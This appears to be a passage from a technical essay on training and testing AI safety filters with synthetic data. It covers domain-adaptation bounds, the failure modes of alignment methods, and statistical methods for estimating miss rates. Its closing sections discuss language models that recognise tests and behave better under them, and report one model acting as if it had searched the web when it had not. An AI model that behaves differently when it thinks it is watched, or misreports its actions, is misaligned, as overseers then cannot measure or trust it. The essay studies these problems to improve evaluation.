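The classifier has two parts. The first turns each input into a list of numbers, its representation, and the second decides from the representation whether to flag the input. The best-known method, the domain-adversarial neural network or DANN, adds a discriminator that tries to tell from the representation whether an input is synthetic or real. Each round of training goes like this:

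1. The network computes representations for a batch of labelled synthetic inputs and a batch of unlabelled real ones.
2. The classifier predicts the labels of the synthetic inputs, and training adjusts both of its parts to reduce the errors.
3. The discriminator guesses where each input came from, and training adjusts it to guess better.
4. Training also adjusts the representation so that the discriminator guesses worse.

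If this works, the discriminator does no better than chance. Other methods replace the discriminator with a formula for the distance between the two sets of data. CORAL, for example, is a form of moment matching that transforms the synthetic data so that its covariances match those of the real data.

### A bound with one term that nobody can measure

The theory behind these methods goes back to 2006, when Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, bounded the error on new data. Let err be the share of all inputs that a classifier gets wrong. For every classifier h that training might choose,

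err_real(h) ≤ err_syn(h) + D + λ,

plus a term for sampling error that shrinks as the samples grow.

- err_syn(h) is the error on synthetic data, which the developer can measure because the synthetic data have labels.
- D compares how often two classifiers disagree with each other on synthetic inputs and on real inputs. It is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair of classifiers that training might choose. Estimating it takes no labels, and the discriminator's success gives a rough idea of it.
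- λ is the lowest value of err_syn + err_real that any single classifier of the chosen type can reach.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that reaches λ. The real error of h is at most the real error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on real inputs. That rate is at most D higher than their disagreement rate on synthetic inputs, which is at most the sum of their synthetic errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

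Alignment methods reduce the first two terms and rely on λ being small. Measuring λ requires labelled real inputs, including dangerous ones, which the developer lacks. λ also changes with the representation. Bouvier, Very and colleagues (2020) explain in *Robust Domain Adaptation* that removing information from a representation never raises D and never lowers λ. In the extreme case, the network gives every input the same representation, so D is zero but the classifier is useless.

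The bound also limits only the overall error, which can be low even if the filter misses most of the rare dangerous cases.

### What no method can guarantee

A small D and a small λ together are enough for learning to succeed. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that covariate shift, the assumption that each input has the same correct label in both datasets, cannot replace either condition. This holds for any learning method and any number of labelled synthetic and unlabelled real inputs.

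The argument for λ uses a construction like the earlier one with odd and even last digits. Suppose that every synthetic input is an odd number and benign, every real input is an even number, and each classifier flags every number below some cutoff. D is tiny, because cutoffs can't separate odd numbers from even ones. Covariate shift holds trivially, because no input occurs in both datasets. But the real inputs might all be benign or all be dangerous, and the developer's data would look the same either way. Any classifier's error rates in these two situations add up to 100%, so its error rate is at least 50% in one of them.

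Ben-David and colleagues also examine reweighting, which gives more weight to the synthetic examples that resemble real inputs. Suppose that synthetic inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that their labels are dangerous below 0.7, benign from 0.7 to 0.9, and dangerous again above 0.9. As before, the classifier flags everything below a cutoff. Training puts the cutoff at 0.7, which gives a 10% error on the synthetic data. All the real inputs lie above 0.9, so the classifier lets them all through. Reweighting concentrates training on the synthetic examples above 0.9, which moves the cutoff to 1, and the classifier then flags every real input.

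With the same training data, reweighting cuts the error from 100% to zero if the real inputs are dangerous, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are benign and the synthetic labels in that region are wrong.

In a recent line of work that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls testable learning with distribution shift, the learner must either return a classifier with low error or reject the real sample. A rejection would be more useful to the developer of a safety filter than a classifier that fails without warning. However, the learner's test uses only unlabelled real inputs, so it can detect a change in the inputs but not in their labels.

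### A perfect alignment that reverses the labels

Alignment can create this problem where none existed. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a single feature. Synthetic inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −1/2 are dangerous. Real inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 are dangerous. A filter that flags everything between −1/2 and 3/2 classifies every synthetic and real input correctly, so λ is zero.

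Now let the representation add 1 to every negative input and subtract 1 from every positive one. Both datasets are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no discriminator can do better than guess. But the dangerous synthetic inputs are now above 1/2, and the dangerous real ones are below it. Whatever a classifier decides about a point, it is right for one dataset and wrong for the other, so

err_syn + err_real = 1

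for every possible classifier. Training would find one with no synthetic error, and it would be wrong about every real input. λ has gone from 0 to 1, although the first two terms of the bound are both zero.

A representation that replaced each real input x with 2 − x would have worked. The real data would again be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the alignment would be just as perfect, but the dangerous inputs would be above 1/2 and the classifier would make no errors. Both representations get the same score on the training objective, so which one the developer gets depends on the network's architecture and on luck.

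The assumption of covariate shift is also less reassuring than it sounds, because in this example it holds for the original inputs but fails for the representations, where the same point has opposite labels in the two datasets.

Too much alignment does seem to hurt real networks, though it doesn't usually reverse every label. Zhao and colleagues trained DANN to transfer between datasets of handwritten digits and house numbers. In four experiments, accuracy on the new dataset rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the original dataset kept improving. A developer would need labelled real data to find the peak and stop training there.

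### When the base rates differ

Zhao and colleagues blame the decline on differences in how common each digit was. For safety filters, the difference is usually far larger. Suppose that half of the synthetic inputs are dangerous, compared with 0.1% of the real ones. If the representations have exactly the same distribution, the classifier must flag the same share of both, say f. Its synthetic error is then at least the gap between f and 50%, and its real error is at least the gap between f and 0.1%. Whatever f is, the two gaps add up to at least 49.9 percentage points:

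err_syn + err_real ≥ |50% − 0.1%| = 49.9%.

A classifier with no synthetic errors flags half of all real traffic, which means at least 499,000 false alarms per million requests.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove this inequality for classifiers that must treat two groups of people alike. The mathematics is the same when synthetic and real inputs replace the two groups. The paper also shows that when alignment is imperfect, the lower bound falls by the total variation distance between the two sets of representations, which is the largest difference in how often any kind of representation occurs.

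For a filter to be wrong on only 1% of synthetic and 1% of real inputs, that distance has to be at least 47.9 points. Given equal numbers of each, a good enough discriminator could then correctly label 74% of inputs as synthetic or real. So a developer who trains on balanced data should worry if the discriminator does no better than chance.

Alignment can raise the false-alarm rate even if the synthetic data are perfect within each class. In the earlier example, benign inputs come from N(0,1) and dangerous ones from N(3,1). Without alignment, training on balanced data puts the boundary at 1.5, with a false-alarm rate of 6.7%. One way to align the data is to match inputs by rank, so that, for example, the median real input gets the same representation as the median synthetic one. The boundary is at the synthetic median, so it now corresponds to the real median, which is almost exactly 0, and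 the false-alarm rate rises to about 50%.

This particular alignment preserves the order of the inputs, so choosing a new threshold on real benign data would repair it. But the training objective only rewards the network for matching the distributions, not for keeping the rare dangerous inputs at the top of that order.

Zhao and Gordon observed the trade-off in data from the 1994 US census, in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had a high income. They trained a network to predict income while a discriminator tried to infer sex from the network's representation. At the strongest setting, the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have a high income fell from 18.9 to 2.8 percentage points, but the sum of the error rates for men and women rose from 27.5% to 36.0%.

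The original lower bound of Zhao and colleagues is weaker. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, or JS, a measure of the difference between two distributions that runs from 0 to 1:

err_syn + err_real ≥ ½ (√JS(labels) − √JS(representations))².

For base rates of 50% and 0.1%, the divergence between the label distributions is about 0.306, so perfect alignment guarantees a total error of at least 15.3 points. The true minimum is 49.9 points, higher than the bound because the inequalities in the proof are loose. Alignment can also fail when the base rates are equal. In the example with reversed labels, the bound is zero, but the errors add up to 100%.

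### Aligning each class separately

One solution is to align the data class by class, matching synthetic dangerous inputs with real dangerous ones and synthetic benign inputs with real benign ones. The goal is for synthetic and real inputs to have the same distribution of representations within each class, a condition Tachet des Combes and colleagues call generalised label shift. The inputs themselves may still look very different, as a rendered lorry and a photographed one do. When the condition holds, the model has the same miss rate and false-alarm rate on synthetic and real data, however common dangerous inputs are in each.

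If synthetic and real data contain different proportions of dangerous examples, a developer can't align their representations both within each class and overall without making the classes indistinguishable. Suppose that in both datasets, dangerous examples have the representation distribution p1 and benign examples have p0. If half the synthetic examples are dangerous but only 0.1% of the real ones are, the overall distributions are 0.5·p1 + 0.5·p0 and 0.001·p1 + 0.999·p0. Setting these equal gives 0.499·(p1 − p0) = 0, so p1 = p0 and no classifier can separate the two classes using these representations. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves the same result for fair classifiers.

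Aligning the classes directly would require labels for the real data, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues align the real inputs with a weighted version of the synthetic ones. The discriminator weights each synthetic example by its class's share of the real data divided by that class's share of the synthetic data. Here the weights are 0.002 for dangerous examples and 1.998 for benign ones.

The real shares are unknown, so the method estimates the weights during training from how often the classifier flags real inputs, much like the base-rate estimate described earlier. If the condition holds, the weights w satisfy Cw = μ, where C is the classifier's table of right and wrong answers on synthetic data and μ describes its answers on real data. Solving this equation directly can be unstable, so the method looks for the non-negative weights that fit best. After each pass through the data, it averages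 the new weights with the old ones.

Even this version fails easily when the danger is rare, because a small error in the false-alarm rate can be larger than the base rate. If the false-alarm rate is 1% on synthetic inputs but 0.8% on real ones, the equation can give a negative base rate. Since negative weights aren't allowed, the best fit then sets the weight of the dangerous class to zero. The discriminator compares all real traffic with only benign synthetic examples, and training pushes real dangerous requests towards those benign examples.

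The theory needs several conditions:

- Every class must occur in the synthetic data, and C must be invertible. With two classes, this only means that the classifier flags dangerous and benign synthetic inputs at different rates.
- Matching the weighted mixes guarantees that the classes match if each class keeps to its own region of the representation, and to the same region for synthetic and real inputs. The example with reversed labels violates this. Its weights are both 1, so weighting changes nothing.
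- If some inputs stray outside their region, the guarantee weakens in proportion to one over the real share of the rarest class. At a base rate of 0.1%, a real error of just 0.1% is enough to make it empty.

The weights help when the classes are common. Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested the method on VisDA, which has about 150,000 rendered images and 55,000 photographs of the same 12 kinds of object. In a second test, they discarded 70% of the rendered images in half the classes. The table shows the accuracy on photographs.

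| Method | All rendered images | Unbalanced rendered images |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 48.4% | 49.0% |
| DANN | 61.9% | 52.9% |
| DANN with estimated weights | 63.5% | 60.2% |
| DANN with true weights | 64.2% | 62.1% |

Ordinary alignment lost most of its benefit when the class shares differed, and estimated weights recovered most of the loss. The estimated weights also beat plain DANN in all 100 digit tasks with varying class shares. But the class shares in those tasks diverged by at most 0.1, and base rates of 50% and 0.1% are at least twice as far apart. The reported accuracies are the best that each method reached at any point in training, measured on labelled real images. A developer without real labels couldn't identify that point, so should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

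Other methods, such as that of Bouvier and colleagues, use the classifier's own predictions on real inputs as labels. This seems risky for a safety filter. If the classifier mistakes a disguised attack for an ordinary question, that prediction becomes the label, and training then makes the attack look even more like an ordinary question to the classifier.

### Adapting without the original data

Alignment normally needs both datasets in one place. Sometimes the owner can't share the labelled data, as when an agency trains a classifier on secret records and releases only the classifier. Source-free adaptation is meant to adapt such a classifier to new inputs by replacing the missing data with Gaussian surrogates. These surrogates are samples of representations, so nobody has to reconstruct a document or image.

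Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Source-Free Domain Adaptation via Distribution Estimation*, get the surrogates partly from the classifier. Its last layer has a weight vector for each class that points roughly towards the centre of that class. They use these vectors as starting points for clustering the unlabelled new inputs, and discard inputs that are far from every centre. The surrogates for each class then come from a Gaussian whose mean has the direction of the classifier's weights and the length of the new inputs' average, and whose covariance comes from the new inputs in that cluster. Training pulls the new inputs towards surrogates of their own class and away from those of other classes. The procedure re-estimates everything after each pass.

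On VisDA, a classifier pretrained on the rendered images reached an average accuracy of 86.5% on photographs this way, without using the rendered images again. The best of six methods that did use them reached 84.3%. Taking each mean directly from the new inputs lowered accuracy to 68.8%. Accuracy also differed widely between classes, at 97.8% for knives and 61.6% for trucks.

The method assumes that each class is roughly Gaussian in the representation, and that the new inputs vary within each class in much the same way as the old ones. *VDM-DA* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes stronger assumptions. Its surrogates have equally common classes, with the same variance for every class and in every direction.

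These assumptions are harder to meet when dangerous examples are rare. Ding and colleagues attribute their success on VisDA to the large number of photographs, several thousand per class. Suppose a developer has 10,000 unlabelled requests, of which ten are dangerous, and 1% of the benign ones land in the dangerous cluster. About 100 of the 110 requests in that cluster are then benign, so the covariance of the "dangerous" surrogates mostly reflects unusual benign requests. Discarding doubtful cases would help, but it would probably also remove the disguised attacks.

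### When the signal is missing from the inputs

A test with very rare positives shows how misleading apparent success can be. *MASH-Bench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) combined four databases of mass shootings in the United States, 6,968 incidents in all, and trained classifiers to recognise the most severe ones. It left out the number of victims, which defines severity, so the classifiers had to rely on features such as the type of place. All four databases are real, but the test has the same structure as moving from synthetic to real data, with labelled data from one kind of source and unlabelled data from another.

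The Gun Violence Archive was the hard case. Only 2 or 11 of its 6,162 incidents count as most severe, depending on the definition, and it lacks five features that the other databases have, including the type of place and the attacker's age. A standard classifier trained on the other three databases had an average recall of zero for the most severe incidents across the settings used to compare alignment methods.

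With CORAL and reweighting, recall on the archive stayed at zero, meaning that neither method found any of the severe incidents. When each of the other databases was used as the unlabelled one, CORAL lowered recall by 0.49 to 0.68 and reweighting lowered it by 0.33 to 0.42. Adversarial alignment with DANN did better on the archive, where its recall averaged 0.28 and reached 0.47 in its best configuration.

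DANN's recall of 0.47 is weak evidence that it even partly helped, because there were so few severe incidents and the figure comes from the best of several configurations. Its average precision, the share of flags that were correct, was 0.19%. Flagging incidents at random would give 0.03% or 0.18%, depending on the definition.

Sharma and Sharma traced most of the failure to the missing features. When they hid the same five features in all the databases, recall on the other three also fell to zero. Giving the classifier the archive's true base rate didn't help either. Alignment can't restore information that one dataset never contained, even if it makes the two datasets look alike.

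### From simulated roads to real ones

Driving research has had more success, mainly by improving the synthetic data. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026) distinguishes two gaps between simulated and real roads. The appearance gap includes lighting and texture, while the content gap concerns what happens in the scene, such as a child running across the street. Alignment is better suited to the appearance gap, since a discriminator can push a network to ignore lighting but can't teach it about children who never appear in the simulation.

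*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) addresses both gaps with a simulated copy of a particular region, called a digital twin, and a generator that turns the twin's scenes into realistic images. The paper reports results for two object detectors, DETR3D and PETR, trained on different mixtures of data. The table gives their mean average precision, a score out of 100 that penalises missed objects and false detections.

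| Training data | DETR3D | PETR |
|---|---|---|
| Real images from the target region | 48.8 | 55.2 |
| Real images from elsewhere | 40.0 | 50.6 |
| General synthetic images | 29.4 | 34.4 |
| General synthetic images and digital twin | 45.5 | 49.1 |
| Real images from elsewhere, general synthetic images and digital twin | 51.0 | 55.8 |

Adding the twin made up for most of what the general synthetic images lacked. DETR3D performed better when trained only on synthetic images than when trained on real images from outside the target region, while PETR performed slightly worse. Both detectors did best when trained on a mixture of real and synthetic images, which worked slightly better than real images from the target region.

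However, much of the twin's content comes from recordings of the place it depicts, because it reproduces real driving clips. A developer who expects a new kind of attack has no recordings to copy. The researchers also made a preliminary attempt at generating rare hazards by editing one clip so that a car overtakes and then stops.

*SynthDrive* (2025) measured the benefit for rare objects more directly. It added 40,026 synthetic A-frame signs and 19,544 synthetic warning tripods to a real driving dataset, with about a fifth as much synthetic data as real data. Average precision on the rare categories rose by 3.5% and average recall by 4.0%. In a separate test on a public dataset, adding 20% synthetic data improved motorcycle detection by 4.0%.

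These gains are modest, and they come from models that also trained on real data. Detectors trained only on simulated traffic can still perform poorly on real recordings, as *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) found for cameras that record changes in brightness. The detectors improved markedly once the training data included even a small share of real recordings.

Warning tripods are also an easy kind of rare hazard to synthesize. Their shape is known, they look much the same everywhere, and nobody disguises them to get past the detector. An accurate rendering therefore captures most of what the detector needs to learn. Generated examples of dangerous requests are much less likely to do that.

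## Measuring safety with synthetic test cases

Developers also use synthetic examples to find out how safe a finished system is. The examples need to be more realistic to show which of two systems is better than to show whether a failure exists, and they need to be most realistic to estimate how often failures will occur in use.

### Three questions for a test

One example is enough to show that a failure exists. If a filter lets through a synthetic request for a nerve agent, and a real attacker could have written that request, the filter has a weakness. This holds even if the generator gets the proportions of attacks wrong or leaves out whole kinds of attack. But a test that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, because the filter may fail on inputs the generator never produces.

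If one of two filters is better at catching every kind of dangerous request, it will score higher on any mix of them. If each filter is better at some kinds, the mix determines which scores higher. Suppose 90% of the synthetic test cases are blatant and 10% are disguised, but only 40% of real dangerous requests are blatant. The test would then give too much weight to performance on blatant requests.

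| | Misses among blatant requests | Misses among disguised requests | Miss rate on stand-ins | Real miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 2% | 30% | 4.8% | 18.8% |
| Filter B | 8% | 15% | 8.7% | 12.2% |

Filter A looks almost twice as good in the test, but in real use it would miss over 50% more. Comparisons were more reliable in the experiment with generated cats and bears, where synthetic error rates tended to rank networks correctly even though the rates could be several times too low.

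Estimating how often failures will occur is the hardest, because the stand-ins need the right proportion of every kind of request and the right difficulty within each kind. OpenAI's standard tests, for example, include prompts that made earlier models misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared the test results with what the models did in ChatGPT after release. GPT-5.4 broke the rules on violent content in 16.9% of the relevant test prompts and the rules on hateful content in 5.7%. In real use the order was reversed, with 13.7 violations per 100,000 responses for violence and 39.0 for hate. The test prompts came from real conversations, so the mismatch presumably arose because OpenAI had selected the difficult ones.

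These prompts were also not very useful for comparing models. Over three releases, the real rate of some kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The test correctly predicted the direction of the change in seven of them. Three of the six failures were ties, because no model produced any extremist content in the test.

### Training and testing on the same generator

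In the earlier example, a filter trained on overly blatant synthetic requests missed 2.3% of similar synthetic requests but 15.9% of real dangerous ones. Training adjusts a filter to do well on the generator's output, so testing it on more examples from the same generator measures only how well it handles that output.

A shared generator can also lead a developer to choose the worse filter. On a test set with equal numbers of blatant stand-ins and real benign inputs, the filter above, which was trained on stand-ins, gets 2.3% wrong, while a filter trained on real data gets 3.7% wrong. On real data, the error rate is 9.1% for the filter trained on stand-ins and 6.7% for the other.

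Testing with a second generator helps only if it covers dangerous requests that the training generator misses. Suppose the training generator covers 70% of real dangerous requests, and the filter misses 5% of those and 60% of the rest. The filter's real miss rate is 21.5%, but a test set from the same generator would put it at 5%. A second generator that covers the same requests and another 10% would put it at about 12%, which is a useful warning but still far too low. Two language models that work from the same written policy probably miss mostly the same requests. Holding out one source at a time, as Fomin did with datasets of malicious prompts, has the same limit.

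### Reweighting the results

If the stand-ins merely come in the wrong proportions, the developer can correct for that with importance weighting. Let m(x) be 1 if the filter misses the dangerous input x and 0 if it catches it. The real miss rate is the average of m over the real dangerous distribution p1, and multiplying and dividing by the synthetic density q1 turns it into an average over stand-ins:

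∫ m(x) p1(x) dx = ∫ m(x) [p1(x)/q1(x)] q1(x) dx.

With N stand-ins x₁, …, x_N, the estimate is therefore

(1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) m(xᵢ), where w(x) = p1(x)/q1(x).

Each blatant request gets a weight of 40/90, or 0.44, and each disguised one a weight of 60/10, or 6. Out of 1,000 stand-ins, filter A misses 18 of the 900 blatant ones and 30 of the 100 disguised ones. The weighted misses total 8 + 180 = 188, which gives the correct miss rate of 18.8%.

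Weighting the stand-ins makes the estimate less precise. Nearly all of the estimate comes from the 100 disguised requests, and by a common rule of thumb, the 1,000 weighted stand-ins give only about as much precision as 265 real examples. The developer also has to know the weights. A discriminator can estimate them, as described earlier, but only from a sample of real dangerous inputs.

Weighting cannot correct for kinds of requests that the generator never writes. Suppose another 10% of real dangerous requests are of such a kind, and the remaining 90% are as before. The weighted sum is then 16.9%, but the real miss rate could be anywhere from 16.9% to 26.9%, depending on how the filter handles the missing kind. With the true weights, developers could at least detect the gap, because the weights would average 0.9 instead of 1. But developers often rescale estimated weights to average 1, which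 hides the gap and amounts to assuming that the filter does equally well on the untested requests.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a filter catches all n real dangerous requests. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of this is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on m is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n·log(1 − m) = −3.0. When m is small, log(1 − m) is close to −m, so the bound is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had never seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happened.

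If a system misses none of 300 real cases, its miss rate is probably below 1%. With thirty cases, the bound is only about 10%. Both estimates assume that the cases are independent and representative. Ten variations on each of thirty attacks are not independent, so they provide an amount of evidence much closer to that of thirty cases than 300.

Synthetic cases can't tighten this bound without an assumption about the generator. Suppose a filter catches all 300 real cases and a million synthetic ones. Suppose also that 1% of real dangerous requests use a disguise that the generator never writes and the filter always misses. The filter would catch the million synthetic cases whether or not such requests existed, so those results are no evidence against this possibility. Only the 300 real cases count against it, because a filter that missed 1% of real dangerous requests would catch all 300 just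 4.9% of the time.

A generator trained only on the real examples can't add information to them. Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026) prove this for Fisher information in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*. Fisher information measures how precisely an unknown quantity, such as the miss rate, can be estimated from the data.

A language model trained on other text can add information, but the developer then has to trust what it learned from that text. Suppose the developer assumes that the generator covers all but a share u of real dangerous requests, and produces those it covers in the right proportions. If the filter catches all N stand-ins, the upper bound on its miss rate is about u + 3/N. With a million stand-ins, the bound is almost exactly u. The obvious way to check u is to see whether the generator could have written each of the 300 real requests. If it could, the same rule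 shows that u is probably below 1%, which is no better than the bound from testing the filter on those 300 requests directly.

### Correcting a large sample with a small one

Pooling real and synthetic results can hide a high miss rate on real requests. Suppose a developer has 100 real dangerous requests, of which the filter misses 16, and 9,900 blatant synthetic ones, of which it misses 2.3%. The pooled miss rate is 2.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.1% to 2.7%. The interval is narrow because the pooled sample is large, but it is far below the 16% miss rate on real requests because 99% of the sample is synthetic.

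There is a better method when the inputs are real and only the labels are scarce. A developer may have thousands of real responses from a model but only enough money for people to judge a few hundred. A second model can grade all of them, though with some errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a way to correct for these errors in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Let f(x) be the automatic grade, 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, and let Y be the human grade. With N responses graded only by machine, X̃₁ to X̃_N, and n graded by both, X₁ to Xₙ, the estimated share of harmful responses is

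(1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)).

The first term is the average automatic grade, and the second is the grader's average error, measured on the small sample.

For example, suppose the grader marks 6.4% of 10,000 responses as harmful. On another 500, it marks 30 as harmful and people mark 20, with 18 marked by both. The grader's rate on the smaller sample is 2 percentage points too high (6% instead of 4%), so the corrected estimate is 6.4% − 2% = 4.4%.

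| Method | Estimate | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic grades only | 6.4% | 0.24, ignoring bias |
| Human grades only | 4.0% | 0.88 |
| Prediction-powered | 4.4% | 0.78 |
| Prediction-powered, with the best λ | 4.2% | 0.62 |

The gain in the third row is modest. Grading millions more responses by machine would lower that row's standard error only to 0.74, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 human grades.

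The correction can make the estimate less precise if the grader is poor. If the grader disagreed with people on 60 of the 500 responses instead of 14, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, much larger than with the human grades alone. To prevent this, *PPI++* (2023) multiplies the contribution of the automatic grades by a number λ chosen from the data. Setting λ to 0 removes the automatic grades, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. Here the best value is about 0.57, and the result is as precise as 1,000 human grades. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to evaluating AI models. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) presents a method that adjusts its reliance on the grader as evidence about the grader's accuracy accumulates.

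The guarantee holds only if both samples are drawn independently from the same distribution, as *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) states, and if the developer did not use the human-graded sample to build the grader. The method therefore corrects bad labels but not unrealistic inputs. If the large sample consists of synthetic cases, the analogous correction is the real miss rate minus the synthetic miss rate. Adding that correction to the synthetic miss rate gives the real miss rate again, so the synthetic cases contribute nothing to the estimate.

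Rare failures are a problem here too. If the grader always misses a kind of harm that occurs in one response in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that none of the 500 human-graded responses contains it, in which case the correction doesn't account for it.

### An attempt to bound the true error

Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, are more optimistic about fully synthetic test cases. They divide the input space into regions, one around each real test example, and compare the classifier's errors on stand-ins and real examples within each region. With unlimited data, their bound is

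err_real ≥ err_syn − Σ pᵢ dᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of real inputs in region i and dᵢ is the average difference in loss between stand-ins and real inputs there. For finite samples, they subtract further terms for sampling error. Their method then searches through many stand-ins for a set that makes the bound as high as possible.

Tests of the new method used three tables of data about bank customers and incomes, eight classifiers and 500 labelled test examples. Too many of those examples came from the rarer class, so the error measured on them was misleading. On the bank marketing data, the true error averaged 10.5% across the eight classifiers. Unselected synthetic examples gave an estimate of 20.5%, while the new method gave 9.5% and was never more than 2.6 points too low.

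These results are less useful for safety than they look. The method gives only a lower bound on the true error, so it can show that a system is bad but not that it is good enough. The theorem also assumes that the synthetic test cases fall into the regions as often as real inputs do. Hoang Thanh and colleagues estimate those frequencies from the generator, whose own accuracy is in doubt. In the main experiments, they also trained the generator on the large real dataset they used to measure the true error. A developer with 500 examples wouldn't have such a dataset.

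When the test was repeated with generators trained on a small sample, the raw synthetic error rose to between 35% and 48%, but the bound stayed between 7.0% and 9.3%. The proof suggests why such poor synthetic examples had so little effect on the bound. The synthetic error minus the penalty can never exceed the error on the real examples when each region is weighted by its share of the synthetic examples. The synthetic examples therefore contribute only those weights, and all the evidence that the classifier makes mistakes comes from the 500 real examples.

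In simulations, the bound got looser as the generator got worse. It was 1.5 points below the true error of about 7% with a perfect generator, and 3.7 points below it with the worst one. Hoang Thanh and colleagues have not tested the method on text or images.

### The need for representative test data

Kulynych and colleagues reach a more cautious conclusion about when synthetic data can do the job of real data. They summarise it in a decision chart for three uses, and their conditions come to roughly this:

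| Purpose | When synthetic data is suitable | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing private data for analysis | The analyses are few and known in advance, and the generator preserves their results | Give analysts controlled access to the real data |
| Adding training data | The generator draws on relevant information that the developer's own data lack, and representative test data exist | Collect a small representative test set first |
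| Making a statistical estimate more precise | The method corrects for errors in the synthetic data, as prediction-powered inference does | Don't trust the result as much as one from real data alone |

The condition in the second row is circular for many developers. They use synthetic data because they have too little real data from the setting they care about, but they need real data from that setting to find out whether the synthetic data helped. Kulynych and colleagues give the example of a hospital that adds generated cases to its training data and sees better results in its own tests. If another hospital with different patients uses the model, the improvement may disappear or reverse, and the first hospital can't find out in advance whether it will.

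Testing a classifier usually takes fewer examples than training one. A few hundred real cases may be too few to train a good classifier but enough to compare two, so a developer who has them should probably keep at least some for testing.

Kulynych and colleagues leave out simulations built to evaluate models, so their chart doesn't rule out the simplest use of synthetic tests, looking for failures.

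### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a conventional filter, which applies the same rule to real and synthetic inputs, a language model may detect that a test scenario is artificial and change its behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tempting situations it treats as real, and never in those it identifies as tests. If it identifies 90% of the test scenarios, the measured rate will be 1%. A test can also overstate the rate if the model behaves worse because it treats actions in a simulation as having no consequences.

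In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 language models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, including ordinary chats and coding sessions. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test. Question wording that works for one model can fail for another, so the researchers used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best questions for each model from a list of 20.

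The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did better than its predecessors, so this problem is likely to get worse.

Some apparent test recognition is actually a reaction to which model wrote the transcript. In a separate experiment, six models judged real-use transcripts that the same six models had produced. The writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, although it should have explained none. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use. When the judge rewrote up to nine of the last messages, the writer's identity still explained at least 8.4% of the variation. This is a generation trace like those that mislead filters, and it can change which model seems best at spotting tests.

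Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not how this ability affects their behaviour. A model with this ability may not consider whether it is being tested unless asked, or may consider it and behave the same anyway. A model could also answer the researchers' questions dishonestly. However, OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being in a test has already influenced the results of tests for misaligned behaviour.

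More realistic scenarios can only partly solve this problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the most serious risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't yet give to models. A model that knows this could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone, however convincing the details are.

### Tests built from real conversations

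One alternative to inventing scenarios is to reuse real conversations. Williams and colleagues take conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next response, and an automatic grader checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour to forecast how the model will behave after release. Once the model is released, the same grader checks its real conversations to measure how accurate the forecast was. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of ChatGPT between August 2025 and March 2026.

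The replayed conversations were judged to be tests about as often as real ones were. GPT-5.2 produced all the responses in the comparison below, and separate copies of it judged whether each transcript came from a test. Another monitor searched the model's reasoning for thoughts about how others would check or grade its work.

| Material | Judged to be a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
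| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 29.06% |

The judge mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py, so making ordinary tests less crude would close some of the gap between the first two rows and the rest. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own old conversations in this comparison. A new model normally continues conversations that a different model began, and the results from Li and colleagues suggest that the earlier model's style could make the replay look slightly different from real use.

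The method is more useful for some questions than others. One encouraging case suggests that it can find failures. GPT-5.1 had a habit of using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. OpenAI learned of this only after release, but an automatic audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it earlier. For comparisons, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's difficult prompts did so in seven.

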